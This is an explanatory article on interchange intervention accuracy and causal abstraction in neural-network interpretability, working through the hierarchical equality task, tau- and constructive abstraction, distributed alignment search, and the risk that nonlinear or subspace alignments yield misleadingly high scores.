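# Approximate causal abstraction and what an interchange intervention accuracy below 100% shows

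## Causal models, interchange interventions and the score

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a measure used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their internal workings. A researcher first guesses what algorithm a trained network carries out and matches the algorithm's steps to places inside the network. She then makes the same change to a step and its matching place, and compares the outputs of the algorithm and the network. IIA is the share of these tests in which the two outputs are the same. The measure is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal description of a system is faithful to a more detailed one.

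Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, proposed the measure and noted that complex networks rarely reach 100%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, report 92% for one hypothesis about a small network that compares objects. The network may follow the algorithm on most inputs and do something else on the rest, or it may follow the algorithm on every input and the researchers looked in slightly the wrong part of it. According to the 2022 paper, a higher score gives more licence to reason about the algorithm instead of the network. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, warn that intermediate scores are "especially hard to interpret". The two views are compatible, but neither helps much unless the reader knows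 what the researchers counted.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value from the others. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) call these equations mechanisms and also specify each variable's possible values. Their models contain no probabilities, and the ones relevant here have no feedback loops, so the inputs and equations determine every other value.

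A hard intervention replaces the equation of one or more variables with a constant. For example, in a model of a house where the heater comes on below 18 degrees, a hard intervention could set the heater to "on" at every temperature. The other equations stay the same, so the intervention affects the room temperature and the electricity bill but not the weather outside.

A trained neural network fits the definition of a causal model. Its variables are its activations, the numbers that its neurons produce on a given input, and its code and weights define the equations. The network is the low-level model, and the proposed algorithm, which has a few interpretable variables, is the high-level model.

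An experimenter can read every activation in a neural network exactly, overwrite it with any number and run the network again, whereas an epidemiologist cannot observe most of the variables that matter to her, let alone set them. For this reason Geiger, Lu and colleagues, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". Having access to all the equations does not mean understanding them, however. Even for a small network trained on the simple task below, Geiger and colleagues remark that the weights give no insight into whether the network follows the obvious algorithm.

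### The hierarchical equality task

The task is called hierarchical equality. Its input is a row of four objects, X1 to X4, and in the version used here each object is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The first two objects form one pair and the last two form another. The correct answer is True when the pairs are alike in this respect, both matching or both mismatched, and False when only one of them matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

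- Y1 is True if X1 and X2 are the same shape.
- Y2 is True if X3 and X4 are the same shape.
- The output is True if Y1 and Y2 have the same value.

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible inputs. A pair of objects can take nine forms, and the two objects are equal in three of them, so Y1 is True on 27 inputs and False on 54. The output is True on 45 inputs and False on 36.

Psychologists have long used the task to study relational reasoning. It suits interpretability because the algorithm is transparent and the task is small enough to check exhaustively. It is still used as a benchmark, and *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses it as the simplest of three tests for a new way of finding the parts of a network that correspond to an algorithm's variables.

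### One interchange intervention, step by step

An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constant is an internal value computed on another input. The experimenter runs one input, called the base, and copies the value from a run on the other, called the source. The table shows an interchange intervention on Y1 in the algorithm.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Y1 | Y2 | Output |
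|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base, with Y1 from the source | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | False | False | True |

Both inputs give False on their own. The swap gives True, because it combines the source's unequal first pair with the base's unequal second pair.

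To repeat the test in a network, the experimenter needs a site for Y1, the neurons (or subspace of activations) matched to that variable. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for this purpose, with two input neurons for each object and eight neurons in its first hidden layer. The first four of those eight are the site for Y1 and the other four are the site for Y2. The experimenter runs the source and records the four numbers at the site for Y1. Then she runs the base, overwrites the same four neurons with the recorded numbers, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The network has one output neuron for True and one for False, and its answer is the one with the larger value. Here the answer is True, as in the algorithm, so the test is a match. Geiger and colleagues verified by computer that the network agrees with the algorithm on every such swap, including swaps that change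 Y1 and Y2 together from two different sources.

Suppose another network also answers all 81 inputs correctly but has a shortcut. One neuron, E, is on exactly when the first pair is equal, and the experimenter uses E as the site for Y1. Another neuron, P, is on when the first two objects are both pentagons. The later layers treat the first pair as equal if either E or P is on. On ordinary inputs P makes no difference, since E is on whenever P is.

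The same base and source now produce a mismatch. The source begins with a square and a pentagon, so E is off, and the swap turns E off in the base run. P stays on because the base begins with two pentagons. The later layers therefore treat the first pair as equal and the second as unequal, and the network outputs False where the algorithm outputs True. The swap has put the network into a state, E off and P on, that none of the 81 inputs can produce. Interchange interventions often do this, which is part of their value, because it can reveal faults that have no effect on ordinary inputs.

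### From single tests to a score

IIA is a simple fraction:

IIA = (interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (interchange interventions tested)

The failure rate is one minus IIA. Copying from input A into input B is a different test from copying from B into A, so the 81 inputs of hierarchical equality give 81 × 81 = 6,561 tests for Y1. The shortcut network fails when the base is one of the 9 inputs that begin with two pentagons and the source is one of the 54 with an unequal first pair. That makes 9 × 54 = 486 failures and an IIA of 6,075/6,561, or 92.6%.

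This network scores about 92%, and its neuron E records Y1 correctly on every input. All the failures come from nine of the 81 bases, each of which fails with two-thirds of the sources. A different network could reach the same score with failures spread thinly across all 81 bases, so the score alone does not show how the failures are distributed.

The original definition by Geiger and colleagues averages over every ordered pair of inputs. Realistic inputs, such as sentences, form far too many pairs to test them all, so researchers test a random sample. They also need a rule for when two outputs are the same. For a classifier or a language model, they usually compare the network's highest-scoring option with the algorithm's answer.

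Definitions differ in one further respect, which can move the score a good deal. The 2022 paper has a worked example in which a tiny network computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, each 1 for True and 0 for False. Its two hidden neurons take the values

h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q

h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q

and the network answers True when h1 + h2 exceeds 1. On (True, True) the sum is 1.05, and on the other three inputs it is at most 0.55, so the network is right every time. The proposed algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, and the alignment (the full matching between algorithm and network) assigns h1 to p and h2 to q.

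Suppose the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False), and we swap the variable for p. In the algorithm, p and q are now both True, so it returns True. The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and outputs False. Testing both variables on all 16 ordered pairs of base and source gives 32 tests. Six fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

Li and colleagues count a pair as a success only if the swap agrees for every variable in the algorithm. No pair in the AND example fails on both variables, so the six failures fall in six different pairs, and the same runs score 10/16, or 62.5%, under this stricter rule. Chang and colleagues compute the score for each variable and average the results, which gives 81.25% here. Percentages from two papers can therefore have different denominators, which a reader needs to check before comparing them.

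### Why task accuracy cannot separate algorithms

The AND network had perfect task accuracy and an IIA of 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues then trained it for one more step, on an interchange intervention it had failed. Its IIA rose to 100%, but its answers on the four ordinary inputs stayed the same, so testing those answers could not have detected the change.

Two algorithms with the same input-output behaviour agree on every possible test set, so a network that matches one perfectly also matches the other. Several such algorithms solve hierarchical equality. One alternative uses the identity of the first object as its only intermediate variable and makes all comparisons in the last step. Like the algorithm with Y1 and Y2, it is correct on all 81 inputs.

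A single swap can distinguish the two algorithms. The base is still (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), and the source begins with two squares. In the algorithm with Y1 and Y2, the swap copies "the first pair is equal" into a run where that was already true, so the output stays False. In the alternative algorithm, the swap replaces the first pentagon with a square. Both pairs are then unequal, so the output changes to True. Because the two predictions differ, at least one of the hypotheses fails this test whatever the network outputs.

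The 0.92 mentioned at the start comes from an experiment of this kind. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, with random vectors as the objects instead of three shapes. They scored the network against three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. For each algorithm, they used an optimisation procedure to search for the best site of a given size. These are the scores for a network with 32 neurons in a layer and the smallest site they tried in the first layer.

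| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the two pairs is equal | 0.93 |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 0.92 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 |

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data. The top two algorithms are compatible, since the one with a single equality variable is the full algorithm with Y2 computed in the last step. The identity algorithm is a rival account of this layer, and its much lower score is decent evidence against it. Task accuracy could not have provided any such evidence. The 0.92 depends on the size of the site. When the researchers allowed a larger site in the same layer of the same network, the score for the first-pair algorithm rose to 0.99.

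Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the test only checks whether the network and the algorithm agree on that input. This is true of 81 of the 6,561 tests for Y1, while the other 6,480 use two different inputs. According to a post from the Stanford AI Lab, such tests are useful where safety or fairness depends on a network following a particular algorithm, because a low IIA can expose a problem that behavioural tests miss.

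*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output under intervention, never its inner variables. The score therefore cannot distinguish between two algorithms that give the same outputs under all the swaps tested.

### How the measure developed

The theory of causal abstraction was developed before it was applied to neural networks. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, defined exact transformations, which are mappings between two causal models that preserve the effects of interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, developed stricter relations, including τ-abstraction. That same year, they and Eberhardt published *Approximate Causal Abstractions*, which allows the match to be imperfect by a stated amount. Geiger, Richardson and Potts carried out interchange interventions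 on language-processing networks in 2020, and Geiger and colleagues connected the technique to the formal theory in 2021. IIA followed in a paper that appeared online in December 2021 and at a conference in 2022. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits later search methods with making these tests practical on large language models, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the score to how Llama, Meta's language model, reasons about cyclic concepts. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues showed that IIA is a special case of approximate abstraction.

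## Stating the exact claim with τ-abstraction and constructive abstraction

A score of 92% measures how close a network comes to satisfying an exact claim, so we must state that claim first. Roughly, the claim is that two procedures give the same result. In the first, a researcher changes the network, runs it, and describes the outcome in the algorithm's terms. In the second, she describes the change in the algorithm's terms, applies it to the algorithm, and runs the algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction has several versions of this claim, which differ mainly in how much they let the researcher choose.

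### The two routes

Beckers and Halpern, in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use an election as an example. In the low-level model, 99 people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters and young singles. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, but it has only the number of yes votes in each group and which side won. The high-level model is a faithful description of the low-level one if

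τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context u and every allowed intervention i.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the election | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_L, M_H | The low-level and high-level models | Voters; groups | Network; algorithm |
| u | The context, meaning everything fixed from outside the model | Each voter's leanings | The input |
| i | An intervention on the low-level model | Air the first advertisement | Overwrite four neurons |
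| M_L(u, i) | The complete state that results | Every vote and the total | Every activation |
| τ | Translates low-level states | Adds up each group and finds the winner | Turns activations into values of Y1, Y2 and so on |
| τ_U | Translates contexts | Collects the leanings by group | Turns input numbers into shapes |
| ω | Translates interventions | Air the same advertisement | "Set Y1 to False" |

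The left side of the equation is the result of intervening on the low-level model, running it, and translating its final state. The right side is the result of translating the context and the intervention first, then running the high-level model with them. Geiger and colleagues treat an input as another intervention, so their version has no τ_U. Both versions compare complete high-level states, including the intermediate variables, whereas IIA compares only outputs.

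The word "allowed" is needed because some interventions have no translation. Suppose somebody bribes voter 3 to vote yes. Her group's total may go up by one or stay the same, so no instruction of the form "set the group's total to 20" describes the bribe. Each model therefore comes with a set of allowed interventions, and the equation needs to hold only for those. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, point out that a high-level intervention can also be meaningless. In the ideal gas law, for example, it is unclear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant.

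### Why exact transformation is too permissive

The earliest of these relations is the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues, in which the researcher supplies both τ and ω. She can choose any ω that reaches every allowed high-level intervention and preserves order, meaning that adding settings to a low-level intervention never removes a setting from its translation. The original definition is for models with random contexts and requires the two routes to give the same probability distribution over high-level states.

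Beckers and Halpern object that one model can be an exact transformation of another even when their causal relations clearly differ. Take two models with the same two variables, X1 and X2, each of which is 0 or 1. In model A, X1 is set from outside and X2 copies it. In model B, both are set from outside and neither affects the other. The only allowed interventions in A set X1, and the only allowed interventions in B set both variables to the same value. Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω translate "set X1 to 0" into "set X1 and X2 to 0", and likewise for 1. Setting X1 to 0 in A and then applying τ gives the same state as making the translated intervention in B, with both variables at 0. The same construction works in the other direction, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in A.

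The problem is that ω produces an effect that should come from a causal mechanism. An equation sets X2 to 0 in A, whereas X2 is 0 in B because ω includes that setting in the translated intervention. A researcher with the same freedom to choose ω could translate each intervention on a network into whatever intervention on her algorithm gives the right answer.

Choosing the probabilities is an easier way to satisfy the definition trivially. If only one context occurs and the models allow no interventions, any two models are exact transformations of each other, since each has only one state to reproduce. Beckers and Halpern rule this out by requiring the relation to hold for every distribution over contexts, which amounts to checking the equation one context at a time. Models A and B still meet this stricter requirement.

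### τ-abstraction

Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to take the choice of ω away from the researcher and derive it from τ. Suppose an intervention makes 20 particular members of the first group vote yes and the other 13 vote no. To find its translation, one

1. lists every low-level state that agrees with the intervention, whatever the values of the other variables;
2. translates each of these states with τ;
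3. checks whether the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values.

Here the results are all the states in which the first group's total is 20, so ω translates the intervention into "set the first group's total to 20". Bribing the voter results in all the states in which her group's total is between 1 and 33. No high-level intervention rules out only a total of 0, so ω is undefined for the bribe, and the bribe cannot be an allowed intervention in the low-level model.

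This rules out models A and B. If τ maps every state to itself, the derived ω maps every intervention to itself. "Set X1 to 0" would then have to be an allowed intervention in B, and it is not.

A high-level model is a τ-abstraction of a low-level model if the commuting equation holds with this derived ω and three other requirements are met. The allowed high-level interventions must be exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones. τ must be surjective, so that every high-level state is the translation of at least one low-level state, and τ_U must be surjective for contexts. Without surjectivity, a high-level model could contain details that have no counterpart in the low-level model. Beckers and Halpern give the example of adding a switch that is always on but would make every other variable behave arbitrarily if it were off. Similarly, an algorithm for hierarchical equality could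 give Y1 a third value, "nearly equal", that corresponds to no activation. No experiment on the network would contradict the algorithm's equations for that value, whatever they were.

The researcher still has to decide which interventions to allow, because relying on the derived ω can give poor results. Suppose the low-level model has an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy. An object of 1 kg at a height of 1 m, moving at 1 m/s, has energies of 0.5 and 9.81 joules. Now suppose we set the mass to 2 kg. Some velocity and height could still produce any combination of energies, so ω translates this into no intervention at all. The high-level model therefore still gives 0.5 and 9.81 joules, although both energies have doubled in the low-level model. Beckers and Halpern deal with this by disallowing interventions on mass alone and keeping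 those that set all three quantities at once. The high-level model is then a proper τ-abstraction, but of a low-level model with fewer allowed interventions. Any claim of abstraction is relative to the allowed interventions, so readers need to know them to understand the claim.

### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction restricts τ further. The low-level variables must divide into non-overlapping groups, with one non-empty group for each high-level variable and one possibly empty group that τ ignores. The value of each high-level variable must depend only on its own group. Beckers and Halpern also require every high-level intervention to be the translation of some allowed low-level one, so a researcher must be able to set each high-level variable alone or in any combination. The voting groups can meet these conditions, but the two energies cannot because mass contributes to both.

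For a neural network, the groups are the sites and the leftovers are the unmapped components. Most interpretability researchers have this version in mind, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion of causal abstraction.

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, apart from minor technical exceptions, any τ-abstraction that supports all high-level interventions is constructive. John Wentworth disagrees in a forum post, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. In his counterexample, the low-level model stores several variables in a shuffled order, along with another variable that records the shuffle. The high-level model has the same variables in their proper order. Recovering any of them requires the variable that records the shuffle, so they cannot each depend on a separate group of low-level variables. Wentworth thinks the counterexample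 works but does not prove that no other τ would make the abstraction constructive.

The example matters for networks even if the conjecture holds. A network could use one neuron on some inputs and a different neuron on others to record whether the first pair is equal. The algorithm with Y1 and Y2 might then describe the network well, but a test of any single neuron as the site for Y1 would fail. That failure would be evidence against the combination of the algorithm and a fixed set of sites.

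### Three operations that make up an alignment

An alignment consists of the groups and, for each group, a map from its activations to the values of the high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations:

- **Marginalization** removes variables. Whatever affected them now directly affects whatever they affected.
- **Variable merge** combines a group of variables into one, whose value is the list of their values.
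- **Value merge** treats different values of a variable as the same value.

Value merging is common in ordinary causal talk. Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to cite crimson as the cause, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Citing red instead merges the shades of red into one value, because the differences between them don't affect whether the bird pecks.

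Their worked example is a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Its three hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

On the input (5, 3), the hidden neurons are 2, 0 and 8, so the output Z is 5. Marginalizing Y3 gives a model in which Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + x1 + x2). A variable merge then combines Y1 and Y2 into one variable, Y\*, whose value on this input is the pair (2, 0). A value merge reduces Y\* to 1 if Y1 is positive and to 0 otherwise. (The paper prints the test as "at least 0", which every ReLU output passes.) The result is a readable algorithm that checks whether x1 is larger, then returns x1 if it is and x2 if it is not.

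This algorithm gives the right output for every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction of the model before the value merge, but that is incorrect if interventions on Y\* are also allowed. Suppose the base is (5, 3) and the source is (1, 10). On the source, Y1 is 0 and Y2 is 9. Copying both into the base run gives Z = ½(0 + 9 + 5 + 3) = 8.5. In the algorithm, the same swap sets Y\* to 0, so the output is x2, which is 3. The outputs differ because the value merge discards the size of the difference between the inputs, which the network uses to compute its answer.

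The operations also help locate where an alignment fails. In the shortcut network, the site for Y1 is neuron E, and neuron P, which detects two pentagons, is left over. Marginalizing P leaves a direct connection from the first two objects to the output. The algorithm has no such connection, so the alignment fails at marginalization.

In the AND network, every hidden neuron belongs to a site, and the problem is that the alignment merges values that are not interchangeable. The neuron h1 is 0.45 on the input (True, False) and 0.50 on (True, True), and the alignment treats both as "p is True". But when h2 is 0.55, the sums are 1.00 and 1.05, and only the second exceeds the threshold of 1.

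### The claim for hierarchical equality

In Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network, Y1 and Y2 have four neurons each in the first hidden layer, and the two output neurons form the group for the answer. Everything between the first hidden layer and the output is left over. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment if the following conditions hold:

- On each of the 81 inputs, the activations at the site for Y1 translate into True if the first pair is equal and False if it is not. The same goes for the site for Y2 and the second pair, and the network's answer is correct.
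- When a researcher fixes the site for Y1 to any activation that translates into True, the network answers True exactly when the second pair of the base is equal. For any activation that translates into False, it answers True exactly when that pair is unequal. The site for Y2 keeps its value throughout.
- The same is true with Y1 and Y2 exchanged.
- When she fixes both sites, the answer is True exactly when their two translated values agree, whatever the base.

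The word "any" makes these conditions demanding. In this network, the four neurons for Y1 are all zero when the first pair is equal. When the pair is unequal, they show one of six other patterns, depending on the shapes and their order, and the later layers have to treat all six alike.

The first four neurons depend only on the first pair, and the later layers get information about that pair only from these neurons. Overwriting them therefore puts the hidden layer in exactly the state that an ordinary input made from the source's first pair and the base's second pair would produce. Since the network is right on all ordinary inputs, it is right after every swap. In the shortcut network, the second condition fails because the later layers still get information about the base's first pair from P after the swap.

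### Building the value map from activations that occur

The researcher has to say which activations mean True. She can stipulate the meanings of the inputs and outputs, for example that two particular numbers stand for a triangle, but she usually has no independent way of knowing what the activations for Y1 and Y2 mean. Geiger and colleagues give a procedure for assigning those meanings. For Y1, she runs the network and the algorithm on the same input and translates the activation at the site for Y1 as the algorithm's value of Y1. After all 81 inputs, the map for Y1 in the hand-built network has seven entries, one for True and six for False.

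The map is undefined for every other activation. For example, no input sets the four neurons to 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, so the map assigns that pattern neither True nor False, and the algorithm makes no prediction for it. The same is true of an average of two recorded activations, unless some input produces that average. The map covers setting all four neurons to zero only because equal pairs produce that activation.

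Lorenz and Tull define interchange abstraction as the relation that interchange interventions check, and they show that it is constructive abstraction restricted to site values that arise in the model's own runs. A network that passes every such test may therefore still behave differently when someone sets a site to a value it never takes in those runs. The restriction applies to each site separately, so it permits combinations of values that never occur together in a run, such as E off with P on.

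The procedure fails when the same activation corresponds to two different values of a high-level variable. Suppose a researcher studying the shortcut network chooses P instead of E as the site for Y1. P is off on 72 of the 81 inputs. The first pair is equal on 18 of these and unequal on the other 54, so "off" would have to mean both True and False. The algorithm is therefore not an abstraction of the network under that alignment, and the researcher can tell this without running any interventions.

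One can still compute a score for P, because in practice experimenters take the algorithm's value of Y1 directly from the source input, without using the map from activations to values. Over all 6,561 pairs of base and source, swapping P gives the same output as swapping Y1 in 4,131 cases, an IIA of 63.0%. But the formal definition of IIA presupposes a proper value map, which P lacks, so strictly speaking this number measures the distance from a claim that cannot be stated.

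In large networks with real-valued activations, two inputs rarely produce exactly the same activations at a site with many neurons. The procedure therefore assigns each activation a single value almost automatically, even if the site has little to do with the variable. So a value map without collisions is weak evidence for an alignment, and most of the evidence has to come from the interventions.

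### What the analyst assumes and what she can test

For hierarchical equality, the parts of the claim divide as follows.

| Part of the claim | How it is settled |
|---|---|
| Which neurons form each site, without overlap | The analyst's choice, or the result of a search |
| What the input and output activations mean | The analyst's choice |
| Which interventions count | The analyst's choice |
| How interventions translate (ω) | Follows from the alignment |
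| True and False both occur for Y1 and for Y2 | Run the inputs |
| No activation has two meanings | Run the inputs |
| Correct answers without intervention | Ordinary accuracy |
| Matching answers after setting Y1, Y2 or both | Interchange interventions |
| Setting Y1 leaves Y2 unchanged | Guaranteed here, because both sites are in one layer |
| The leftover neurons play no separate role | Tested only through their effect on the answer |

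The hypothesis includes the analyst's choice of neurons and how she matches them to the algorithm. If the tests fail, the algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right but matched to the wrong neurons. Searching for better neurons is reasonable, but how strongly a success supports the hypothesis depends on how freely she may search and whether she may use nonlinear or learned matchings.

The exact claim covers all allowed interventions, so a single mismatch refutes it for the alignment being tested, while confirming it requires running every possible test. This is feasible with 81 inputs. Setting Y1 or Y2 alone takes 6,561 runs each, and setting both from two different sources takes 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441. For a language model, a perfect score on a sample doesn't prove the exact claim. The shortcut network's score of 92.6% with E as the site refutes the exact claim for that alignment, and a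 single failed test instead of 486 would have refuted it too.

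## Restricting how algorithm variables may be matched to the network

Researchers usually report the IIA of the best alignment they could find, so the score depends on which alignments they were willing to consider. They have used three classes of sites:

- **Groups of neurons.** The site for Y1 is a set of whole neurons, such as the first four neurons in the hand-built network.
- **Linear subspaces.** The site is a set of directions in the space of activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, so the same neuron can contribute to the sites for Y1 and Y2.
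- **Nonlinear maps.** The researcher passes the activations through an invertible function of any shape, and the site is a set of the function's output coordinates.

A group of neurons is a special case of a linear subspace, which is a special case of a nonlinear map. Allowing a wider class of matches therefore cannot lower the best available score. It is hard to tell how much of an increase reflects the network and how much reflects the researcher's freedom to choose the match.

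### Distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues use another tiny network for logical AND to show why groups of neurons can be too narrow a class. Its inputs p and q are again 1 for True and 0 for False, and its hidden neurons are

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network's weights rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees, so each neuron's value is a mixture of the two inputs. The network answers True when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which is correct on all four inputs.

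Suppose we match h1 to p and h2 to q. With base (False, True) and source (True, True), we replace the base's value of p with the source's. The algorithm returns True, but the network adds h1 = 0.60 from the source to h2 = 0.94 from the base, gets 1.54, and outputs False. If we test both variables on all 16 ordered pairs, two of the 32 tests fail, so the IIA is 93.75%. Rotating (h1, h2) back through 20 degrees recovers p and q exactly, and swaps in those coordinates never fail. The network therefore follows the algorithm perfectly, and the missing 6.25% comes from requiring each variable to match a whole neuron.

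Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation when nobody knows it in advance. The researcher takes a trained network, freezes its weights, and chooses a layer and a number of coordinates for each variable. Starting from an arbitrary rotation, she repeats these steps over many examples:

1. Run the base and the source, and record the layer's activations in both runs.
2. Rotate both sets of activations with the same orthogonal matrix, which changes the coordinates without stretching anything.
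3. Overwrite the base's coordinates for Y1 with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output under the same swap, and adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more probable.

If the columns of a matrix P are the directions assigned to Y1, steps 2 to 4 replace the base's activations with

h_new = h_base + P Pᵀ(h_source − h_base)

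The intervention transfers only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. Step 5 uses cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network gives more probability to the algorithm's answer. Unlike IIA, this loss changes smoothly with the rotation, so gradient descent can minimise it.

For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues trained each rotation on 640,000 examples. Some examples swapped one variable, and others swapped both, each from a different source. They compared the rotations with two ways of choosing whole neurons. These scores are for the algorithm with Y1 and Y2. True and False were equally common, so guessing would score about 0.50.

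| Sites | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best windows of adjacent neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons closest to a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Learned rotation (16 neurons per layer) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The gap in layer 1 is large, but 0.60 understates how well whole neurons can do. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, so the search covered only windows of adjacent neurons. The 0.73 shows that it missed better groups. The perfect score came from giving each variable eight coordinates, so that the two together took up the whole layer. With one coordinate each, the same network scored only 0.88.

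### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

Rotations are one kind of invertible function among many. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any invertible function on each hidden layer. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The inputs are countable, as the set of all possible sentences is.
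2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that produces it outright, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The match covers interchange interventions, not arbitrary settings of a site.

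The proof is easiest to follow for Y1 in hierarchical equality. We number the 81 inputs and choose a function that turns a layer's activations into coordinates that each contain the input's number. One coordinate is the site for Y1, and another is left over. After a swap, the site contains the source's number and the leftover coordinate contains the base's. The 81 × 80 = 6,480 combinations of two different numbers never occur in an ordinary run, so we can choose which activations they translate back into. For each combination, we pick activations for which the network already gives the algorithm's answer, so every test succeeds. Such activations exist by assumption 3, and there are always enough unused ones because activations are real numbers and the combinations are only countable.

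In this construction, the function is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the later layers only need to be able to output True and False. The resulting IIA of 100% is therefore no evidence about how the network compares the objects.

The second assumption is essential, and the hand-built network violates it because every equal first pair produces the same activations at the site for Y1. Under the rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, copying a square into the earlier base (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) should change the output to True, while copying another pentagon should leave it False. But sources that begin with two squares or two pentagons produce identical hidden activations if their second pairs match, so no function of that layer can pass both tests. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the architecture of most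 language models, satisfy the assumption almost surely before training. They also found no such collisions in the small networks they studied.

The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but not that it can be learned from a sample of runs. It also does not cover untrained networks, because they do not solve the task. The evidence on both points is experimental.

### Scores on networks that cannot do the task

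Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network, a nonlinear map built from invertible layers. In networks trained on hierarchical equality, rotations again did much worse in the last layer than in the first, while the nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect scores in all three layers. So the conclusion that Y1 and Y2 are found in the first layer depends on considering only linear maps.

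With the most complex map tested, the search reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

The results were more extreme for language models from the Pythia suite, which had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size on test examples that the search had not used. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task in training.

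A model that gets the answers wrong can still get a perfect IIA score. Tests in which base and source are the same input measure ordinary accuracy, but a test set of randomly paired sentences contains hardly any of them. Reporting ordinary accuracy next to IIA would expose the problem.

Rotations gave better evidence than nonlinear maps in these experiments. In the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost 100% at every stage of training, even before the model started to learn the task at about step 3,000. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal reason to prefer linear maps. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear search may partly learn the task.

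Another argument for linear maps is that each layer reads the previous one through a matrix of weights, so information in a linear subspace is easy for the network to use. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks do store information in linear subspaces, and much interpretability research relies on it. But there seem to be exceptions. For example, some evidence suggests that language models represent numbers on a helix. If a network encodes Y1 nonlinearly, a low score for rotations may only show that the researcher excluded the right site. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case.

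Sutter and colleagues call causal abstraction "vacuous" without assumptions that restrict how variables are matched to the network. I think the word is fair for the claim that some map exists, but it would be too strong for a learned map that works on new kinds of input. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low.

### Dormant pathways in linear subspaces

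A rotation is too simple to serve as a general lookup table, but it can still produce a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

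With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. After such a swap, the output matches the source's for any base and source, even though the third neuron is unchanged. The swap uses variation in the disconnected first neuron to activate the dormant second one, which then affects the output through a pathway the network never uses in ordinary runs.

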